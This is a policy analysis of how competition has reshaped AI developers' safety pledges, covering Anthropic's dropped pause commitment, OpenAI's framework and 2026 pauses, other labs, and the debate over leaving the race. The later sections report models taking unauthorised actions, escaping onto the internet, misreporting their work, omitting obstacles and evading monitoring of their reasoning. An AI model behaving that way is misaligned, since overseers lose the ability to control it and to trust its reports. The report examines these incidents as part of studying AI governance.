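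The company also blamed governments. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes its complaint that safety discussions "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Anthropic had hoped its policy would inform AI laws, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes it as saying that only "some parts of this theory of change" had worked.

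Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length on the day Anthropic published it. He argued that the old policy gave staff a bad incentive to conclude that a model hadn't passed a high threshold, because admitting that it had would have triggered extremely burdensome safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund consider this one of the two main justifications for the change, along with the collective action problem.

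Karnofsky also thought the higher standards were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders expected that within about two years they might have models that needed protection against theft by states. He saw no way to provide it in that time except by stopping development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. The goal of making models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons had been difficult but achievable, and he believes the old policy pushed the company to meet it.

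A third argument is that tests may not show clearly when a model becomes dangerous, although the pledge assumed they would. Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Karnofsky said that nine months later, after a randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused alone in that situation would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

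All these reasons are serious, but they support different policies. Bad incentives and unreachable standards are good reasons to rewrite the thresholds, and Anthropic could have done that while still promising to pause at a better-defined point. Only the argument about rivals is a reason to drop the promise, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers pulled ahead, "has not yet arisen".

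### Whether a pledge can change what rivals do

Some critics say Anthropic misunderstood the purpose of a commitment, which is to influence what others do before they start racing. They consider it a mistake to judge a commitment by whether keeping it would be sensible once the race has begun. One critic compared the pledge to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a nuclear attack may do no good, but a country is less likely to be attacked if everyone expects it to retaliate.

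The comparison is flawed because a threat to retaliate makes attacking worse for the attacker, whereas a promise to pause whatever happens lets a racing rival pull ahead unopposed. A promise to do whatever the rival does is closer to deterrence. The two games from the start of this report show the difference. Suppose developer A makes a promise, B believes it, and each can see what the other does. The numbers are B's results.

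| Game and A's promise | B slows | B races | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, A slows whatever B does | 3 | 4 | Race |
| Prisoner's dilemma, A matches B | 3 | 2 | Slow |
| Assurance game, A slows whatever B does | 4 | 3 | Slow |
| Assurance game, A matches B | 4 | 2 | Slow |

An unconditional promise to pause works if rivals race only out of fear, but not if they would rather win alone. A promise to match rivals works in both cases. Karnofsky believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, as B does in the first row. If he is right, a conditional promise could be better than the old pledge.

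But version 3.0 is a weak way of making one. A rival that slowed down couldn't be confident that Anthropic would follow, because Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough and whether *every* competitor qualifies. Anthropic's board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust. Karnofsky describes the promises about competitors as a signal of intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem.

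The old pledge had similar weaknesses. After October 2024, a careless rival could trigger its exception, and the board could rewrite it at any time. The other large developers adopted their own frameworks without making an equally broad promise to stop, so there is little sign that the pledge changed their plans. Nobody has tried a binding pledge, so this doesn't show that one would have failed too. To bind itself, a company would need to give someone else the power to stop it, for example through a law or a contract with a rival.

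### Staff who called it binding

Another complaint is that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. A longtime critic says the company's employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He recalls that they said this when he accused Anthropic of breaking a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and that they told him he was free to disbelieve that promise but should hold the company to the pledge.

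Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He says he never thought unilateral commitments were a good idea, and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Mowshowitz thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, which makes it harder for other companies and governments to trust it. He also thanks Anthropic for saying so openly instead of waiting to break the pledge when it mattered.

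Williams and Freund agree that many people understood the pledge as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them, even though a footnote stated the exception. This matters for the race to the top because Amodei's account of recruiting depends on people choosing Anthropic for its responsible practices. If Anthropic can drop a practice once it becomes too burdensome, a sensible recruit will give the company less credit for the next one, and rivals will have less reason to copy it.

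### GovAI researchers' assessment

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why and added other measures. They prefer the third option because they think it is better to be honest than to leave in place a promise that the company won't carry out.

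Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguard but changed the starting point for future ones. They explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is common, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place where the strong ones would have before.

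They have several other worries:

- Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report admitting such risks won't cause the alarm that a pause would have caused.
- Other companies may cite the change as a reason to weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new reports.
- If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it was.
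- Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. This criticism is useful because neither promise would lose Anthropic much of its lead, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why they are missing.

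There is now a little evidence about whether the softer goals affect what Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February the company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at getting past its biological and chemical safeguards as all the outside hackers in its reward programme combined. The company says it did so on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded, and one success on a research project does not show what it would do if a goal required slowing down.

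### What Anthropic did without the pledge

Anthropic dropped the pledge in the same month that it began one of its most expensive delays, holding back its Mythos-class models.

In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier practice tasks in reinforcement learning. Most of this training had resumed by the start of September.

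This narrow pause came after something had already gone wrong, while the old pledge was meant to prevent harm. Anthropic was also the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its customers and regulators would probably have expected something similar from any company in its position.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is better evidence of voluntary restraint. On 30 November Amodei said the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It would use the time to better protect the model's files and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. According to WPXI, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

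Six weeks is short compared with the years of work that Karnofsky thought the strictest security might need. But first place on Epoch AI's index typically changes hands about every seven weeks, so a delay that long could be enough for a company to lose the lead. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. That helps explain why the company can accept a delay of weeks but is reluctant to promise an open-ended one.

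Outsiders can't confirm the original date, as Tech Trenches objected, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. The post's critic accepts that the schedule probably did change, because the company had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" to a new model in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The prospectus is some evidence of the delay, but not of the exact dates. An evaluator with access like METR's could largely answer the objection by comparing the company's earlier plans with the day training starts and publishing the result.

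Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise isn't evidence that the market rewarded caution. But the rise does suggest that investors didn't expect six weeks to do much damage.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same prospectus that Anthropic won't pace AI development on its own. The delay is a partial exception. Anthropic acted alone, but only for as long as it thought it could, and it kept launching products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

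### What each view can claim

For people who think racing is unavoidable, the most useful fact is that Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it expected a rival to make keeping it harmful, before any rival had done so. Tech Trenches says that "the reasoning was sound, no one had to lie", and that the promise still didn't survive once it became a disadvantage. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it withdrew it. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that this growth caused the withdrawal, but a company with more to lose has a stronger reason to avoid an open-ended pause.

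This supports the pessimists more than the inevitability view. Competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, but its leaders still chose to delay Mythos and then a training run. These delays were too short to show whether rivals made up the lost progress.

Supporters of the race to the top can point out that the existing safeguards stayed, the Risk Reports gave outsiders new information, and Anthropic held back when no rule required it to. But competition didn't protect the pledge to pause, the most important promise in the policy. Anthropic also faced no obvious penalty for breaking it, since its app rose to the top of the download charts within about a week. A better measure of the penalty would be whether fewer safety researchers accepted its job offers after February than before, but no one has published those figures.

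Anthropic's decisions fit the view that a developer will accept a setback for the sake of safety only if the setback is limited. It kept safeguards that add about 5 per cent to the cost of running some models, and accepted delays of weeks or months whose length it controlled, but it gave up the promise to pause, which could have stopped it for years. January will be a harder test if the safety work isn't finished and a rival has just released a better model, because Anthropic would then have to decide whether to extend the delay when it could see what it was losing by waiting.

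## How other developers' safety commitments have changed under competition

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing its pledge. Other developers are seldom this open about their reasons, and a company can weaken a promise for reasons that have little to do with rivals, for example because it learned that a test doesn't work, found a safeguard too expensive, or lost interest once governments stopped asking.

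Competition has eroded a safety commitment if a developer made a fairly definite promise and then, because of its rivals, weakened it, broke it or kept it late. The best evidence of the developer's reason is its own words, in a policy or an internal message. Accounts from staff are weaker evidence but still useful. Timing alone proves very little, because the leading developers release models so often that almost any decision comes within a few weeks of a rival's launch.

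### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's first promise about rivals was to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Felstead (2025) quotes this promise from OpenAI's Charter in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the promise has had no visible effect on its competition with Anthropic.

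The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "high" model could make existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI may release one only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A "critical" model could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

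If another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
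- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reports that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who responded.

The clause explicitly lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to rivals, but OpenAI hasn't announced that it has done so. The conditions for such exceptions are also fairly demanding. OpenAI must remain safer than the careless rival, and Anthropic's exception of October 2024 required it to urge the American government to act.

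The condition about overall risk makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second unprotected model may add little danger. The condition also covers AI that improves itself, but the same reasoning doesn't work for AI that escapes human control, because one company's uncontrolled model doesn't make another's any safer.

Even with misuse, small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose one careless developer creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and each other developer that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. Each could say its own addition isn't meaningful, but if nine relax their safeguards, the total reaches 19 per cent.

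The same revision that lets OpenAI respond to careless rivals also shows it adopting rivals' practices, which is evidence of a race to the top. In the footnotes, OpenAI says that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. It said that the risks of persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of them needed solutions across society. It didn't mention rivals, so there isn't good evidence that competition led it to weaken this commitment.

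Because of legal obligations in California and Europe, OpenAI later addressed part of the subject again. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets those obligations, covers "harmful manipulation". A company can remove a danger from its voluntary policy more easily than from a document that regulators expect.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify a level of assurance. If OpenAI can decide what "sufficiently" means, it can accept weaker evidence under pressure without invoking the clause about rivals.

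### Less time and computing power for safety

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to draw attention away from Google, and that staff had only nine days for safety tests. According to people who spoke to the newspaper, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch was stressful for its teams.

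If these accounts are right, a rival's schedule directly reduced OpenAI's testing time. This is the clearest such case outside Anthropic, but OpenAI had promised to test its models without committing to a length of time.

A year later the Financial Times reported that testers who had been given about six months with GPT-4 now had days with newer models, and that some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI published its new framework shortly after these reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

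In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It was building automated tests while continuing slower studies by experts. A small update may need less testing than a new model, and a computer can run some tests much faster than a person can, so faster testing isn't necessarily careless.

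But one person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automated tests are also least likely to find dangers that nobody thought to test for. And if OpenAI releases models more often because its rivals do, competition is still part of the reason that tests are shorter.

Researchers could check this if developers published how much time outside testers had before each release. If competition is the cause, testing should be shortest when a rival has just released a better model or is about to, even after accounting for how much the developer's new model differs from its last one.

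OpenAI made a more definite promise. In July 2023 it said it would devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on control of very capable AI. It dissolved the team within a year. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

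OpenAI promised a specific amount of computing power over a specific period, and it appears to have broken that promise. Leike blamed the company's focus on products, which it builds to compete for customers, but his statement doesn't show that OpenAI allocated its chips out of fear of a particular rival. High demand for ChatGPT could have led even a company without rivals to allocate them the same way.

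### Google's late safety report

Google promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports on its significant new models, including the results of safety tests. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Twenty-two days later, it published a short model card, which summarised how the model works and how Google tested it. A longer document with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities followed on 28 April, 34 days after the release. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.

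Google replied that the first release was experimental and that it publishes full documentation when a model becomes generally available. Google's promise to the White House set no deadline, so whether Google broke it depends partly on what counts as a release. But the public was already using the model, and a safety report is meant to inform people about a model they can use.

A month before the launch, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". The memo is direct evidence of competitive pressure at Google, but it doesn't mention safety reports.

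Writing up finished tests needn't delay a product, because a few people can do it while others prepare the launch. If Google had finished its tests by 25 March, competition is a poor explanation for publishing the results a month late. If it hadn't, competition may have led it to release the model too early, which would be much more serious. Dated test records would show whether the tests were finished by then.

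Companies may also have become less careful about their promises because governments stopped asking about them. The administration that had requested the promises left office in January 2025, and Axios notes that global AI summits now focus more on selling AI than on limiting it. Tegmark blames the companies too. He told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

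In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google also says that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer uses them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm a rival's action and announce its own response. Google could use its wording to justify leaving out a safeguard simply because others haven't adopted it.

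### Meta and xAI

Meta kept its promise to publish a framework before the Paris summit, but the framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It had no threshold for a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

Meta's highest risk level can also depend on rivals' models, because a model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If another company's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it. Such a clause can have the same effect as OpenAI's without mentioning competitors or requiring an announcement.

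When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it described its tests of whether they could help with weapons or hacking in a few sentences and published no detailed results. Anyone could download the models, so Meta couldn't withdraw them if the tests had missed something. There is no public evidence that Meta left out the results because of competition. Meta's safety commitments were vague enough that it could comply with most of them while disclosing very little.

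xAI's record is worse. The draft it published for the Paris summit applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline of 10 May 2025 and published the full version in August, more than three months late.

On 9 July, xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised it. Six weeks later, xAI published a model card together with its framework. Growing legal requirements in Europe may have contributed to this, as may the criticism from rivals' staff, which is how Amodei says reputational pressure works.

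xAI was the newest of these companies and was trying to catch up, so competition is a natural explanation for its missed deadlines. But no public statement or document confirms it, and other developers under similar pressure published more. The priorities of xAI's management probably mattered as well.

### Studies that score the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises the companies had made since 2023. The researchers listed actions that would show a company was keeping each promise, then searched public information for evidence of those actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting the files that make up a model was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on that promise.

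A zero for security means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that earned a point. The company may still have had defences that it had good reasons not to describe. OpenAI's high score may overstate its safety work, because a company gets credit for publishing test results whether its staff spent nine days on the tests or six months.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to say at what level of capability they would pause development.

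They also calculated that a company that adopted every good practice already found in any of the frameworks would score 52 per cent. If every developer copied its rivals' best practices, the frameworks would improve a great deal but still miss almost half the marks. To improve further, somebody would have to introduce new practices, or a law would have to require them.

In the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies from A to F using public information and survey answers. The table shows the grades for five companies beside SaferAI's scores from July 2025.

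| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework | AI Safety Index, December 2024 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C |
| Meta | 22% | F | D |
| xAI | 18% | D− | D |

All five grades rose during a year of intense competition, which counts against the idea that competition lowers every safety practice at once. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the institute changed some of its indicators between editions. In December 2025, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it isn't neutral, although outside experts assign the grades.

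Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind for its framework but lower on the index. A developer can write a well-organised document without behaving carefully, and outsiders can grade the document much more easily than the behaviour.

All three studies mostly measure what companies disclose. They can't show how hard testers tried to find dangerous behaviour, what a company does with a model before releasing it, or whether an executive overruled the safety staff. They also don't test why a company scored badly. To measure whether safety practices have eroded, researchers would have to score the same practices repeatedly by the same criteria and compare changes in the scores with how close each company was to its rivals at the time.

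### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has also given up speed for safety, which would be surprising if competition simply eroded safety commitments. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it was slowing down because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*, this was one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

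Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes what OpenAI did:

- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models that it intended to release.
- It kept its largest planned run of such training on hold while it studied smaller ones.
- It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume case by case.
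- It extended automatic monitoring to much more of its models' activity. Unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. The monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Anthropic's biological safeguards add about 5 per cent to running costs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's applies mainly to its own research and testing.

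The incident is the best explanation for these measures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new measures were aimed at that failure. Competition may have contributed to the mistake if OpenAI put off monitoring to save time or computing power, but Pachocki didn't give that as a reason in his explanation.

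OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. In 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before it had a critical model. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI both declared Astra a critical model and described the safeguards required for that level. It began releasing the model two days later. Because OpenAI set the requirements and judged that it had met them, outsiders can't tell how much its wish to release Astra influenced them.

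A second halt followed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Some of the work may have been paused for longer, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said in mid-November that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

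РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it made its 11-day pause despite losing ground to competitors. That is plausible, but the pause, like Anthropic's delays, was short enough for the company to recover from.

### The shelved model and what OpenAI released next

The Associated Press reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*). OpenAI told Bloomberg that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at telling users what kind of work it had done, or at "staying within scope and authorization", which means it sometimes did things that nobody had authorised.

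This decision is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a finished product after testing it, and no attack on another company forced it to stop. But customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions or misleads them about its work, so the decision protected OpenAI's reputation with businesses as well as the public. It is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were dangerous to outsiders but excellent for customers.

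OpenAI kept releasing other models. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, which OpenAI had given a "Critical" cybersecurity rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped produce working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. On 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

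Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on these models. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to meet the framework's high level for AI self-improvement.

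Leaving out obstacles is similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The newer model may still be much better than GPT-6.1, and running both on the same tests would show whether it is. But on that measure, OpenAI released a model that was worse than the one it replaced. Mowshowitz adds that similar scores may mean the company is losing ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading and the problem harder as models improve.

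Bloomberg points out that OpenAI released the new model days before Anthropic's stock market listing and presented it as better and much cheaper than Anthropic's on a test of professional work. Competition clearly affected how OpenAI marketed the model and may have affected the release date, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standard to meet that date.

The day after the release, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. It says the training environments for frontier models no longer have live access to the internet. OpenAI has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, even though this slows its releases. The rewritten Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced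 in August is a separate document. It will be better evidence of how competition affects OpenAI's promises, because it will show whether OpenAI keeps, drops or widens the clause about careless rivals.

### Other explanations for OpenAI's restraint

Siegler lists the explanations that cynics gave for the slowdown in August. The leading companies might want to shut out competitors or control their spending before going public, or they might have run out of computing power.

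OpenAI's actions only partly fit these explanations. Pausing its own training doesn't hinder a competitor, although asking for rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow might. A pause frees some computing power, but a company short of it would have little reason to add monitoring that uses 20 per cent more. Financial motives are harder to rule out, because OpenAI was raising money and investors may have wanted to see that it could prevent another break-in.

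Government pressure also grew during these months. When OpenAI paused in August, the White House was already planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. A company that expects officials to examine its next model has a reason to fix obvious faults first. This pressure may have reinforced the decisions, but the two halts in training followed specific security failures, and OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 because of a particular test result.

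Delayed releases may soon become a poorer measure of restraint. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, reports that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are more capable but harder to control, and that some may never reach the public. The companies were debating whether to keep such models in-house or to stop training more advanced ones. A developer that withholds a model from the public but uses it to build the next one gives up sales without necessarily slowing down.

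## Whether a developer that fears the race should stay in it

The companies that paused in 2026 all stayed in the race. Some people who fear the race think a careful company should leave it altogether, and that its employees should resign if it won't. Others reply that this would give the lead to less careful companies.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which helped make their models more capable. In his announcement, quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

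He said many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He called joining that race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company shouldn't take.

Coxon told CNN that current models couldn't cause human extinction, but that a system might soon improve itself faster than people could supervise it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies skip steps in overseeing their models. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in making Anthropic's technology sound powerful.

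Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. But Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. He and Coxon made opposite choices despite having similar fears, so their disagreement can't be only about how great the danger is.

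### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Scott Alexander made the best-known case against the view that a developer that fears the race has a duty to leave it. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sorts plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups, which he adapted from the AI Futures Project.

Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully for decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on making people more intelligent, or governments would strengthen the pause so it could last indefinitely.

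Plan C is the fallback if nobody can arrange a global pause. It depends on companies whose leaders take the alignment problem seriously, and it has four steps:

1. These companies get as far ahead of less careful ones as they can.
2. When their models are close to superintelligence, they agree to pause together.
3. They "burn the lead", which means they spend the time they have gained on alignment research.
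4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned just before a less careful rival catches up.

They pause late because they want the most advanced models available for the research. They can spend only as long on it as their joint lead lasts, so a two-month lead gives them two months. Under its current policy, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model while it is clearly ahead, which resembles this plan for a single company.

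Alexander prefers Plan A and says people should work as hard as they can for it. But he thinks it may well fail, and that some campaigners are giving up the fallback in exchange for little or no improvement in the chance of a global pause. He calls their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As he describes it, it makes three demands:

- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect others to go on racing.
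- Employees who take it seriously must quit, whether they work on capabilities or on safety, and even if their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to continue.

This could damage Plan C. If the careful companies stop, they have no lead to use for safety. If their most worried employees quit, the companies lose alignment researchers and people who might insist on pausing when a pause is needed. A company could then reach the critical point first and use none of its lead for safety.

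### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz starts from the opposite presumption, that the obvious course for someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone is to stop and to tell others to stop. He thinks continuing requires a very good reason, and that "someone else will do it" isn't one. He also rejects Alexander's comparison between working at an AI company and using its products, because developing a dangerous system is very different from adding slightly to its sales.

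He also thinks public resignations obviously work. In *The Curve Bends You*, his account of a conference for AI researchers and policy people, he credits Coxon, the Hugging Face break-in and related events with alarming employees and getting Washington's attention. Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, and four days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation had an effect, but more than 1,000 employees had already asked in July for a way to slow development. Jan Leike's public departure from OpenAI in 2024 had no comparable effect. Coxon's resignation probably mattered more because it came soon after a break-in that seemed to confirm his warning, and because Hubinger backed him from inside the company. Another resignation at a quieter time might achieve much less.

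Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may fail and that the world should prepare for that, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee followed SURA. But he doubts that one more resignation would harm it, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans. A warning that persuades politicians to support a pause may also persuade a chief executive to take alignment more seriously.

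This last argument is strongest for someone like Coxon. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and worked on capabilities, so his departure took little from the company's alignment research. If Hubinger resigned, Anthropic would lose much more of what Plan C requires. Coxon also doesn't quite fit Alexander's definition of SURA, because he called for coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

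### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C because anyone can adopt it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) says the plan amounts to the same thing as an openly jingoistic argument for accelerating. In both cases, people reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good side, so they should build it first.

Buterin argues against Alexander using Alexander's own earlier writing. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, which work equally well for anybody. Logical debate is asymmetric because true claims are easier to support with evidence, while violence is symmetric. Buterin draws from this and similar essays the rule that people should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same,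 and he thinks Plan C breaks it.

Suppose two developers both follow the plan. At their current speed, one will reach the critical point in 36 months and the other in 42, so the leader has six months to use for safety. Each believes it is the careful one, and both start working one and a half times as fast. They now arrive in 24 and 28 months, which leaves the leader only four months for safety and gives society a year less to prepare.

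In a direct reply to Buterin, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a pause that includes everyone, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. Pace, who finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful, says Alexander also offered analogies for supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction.

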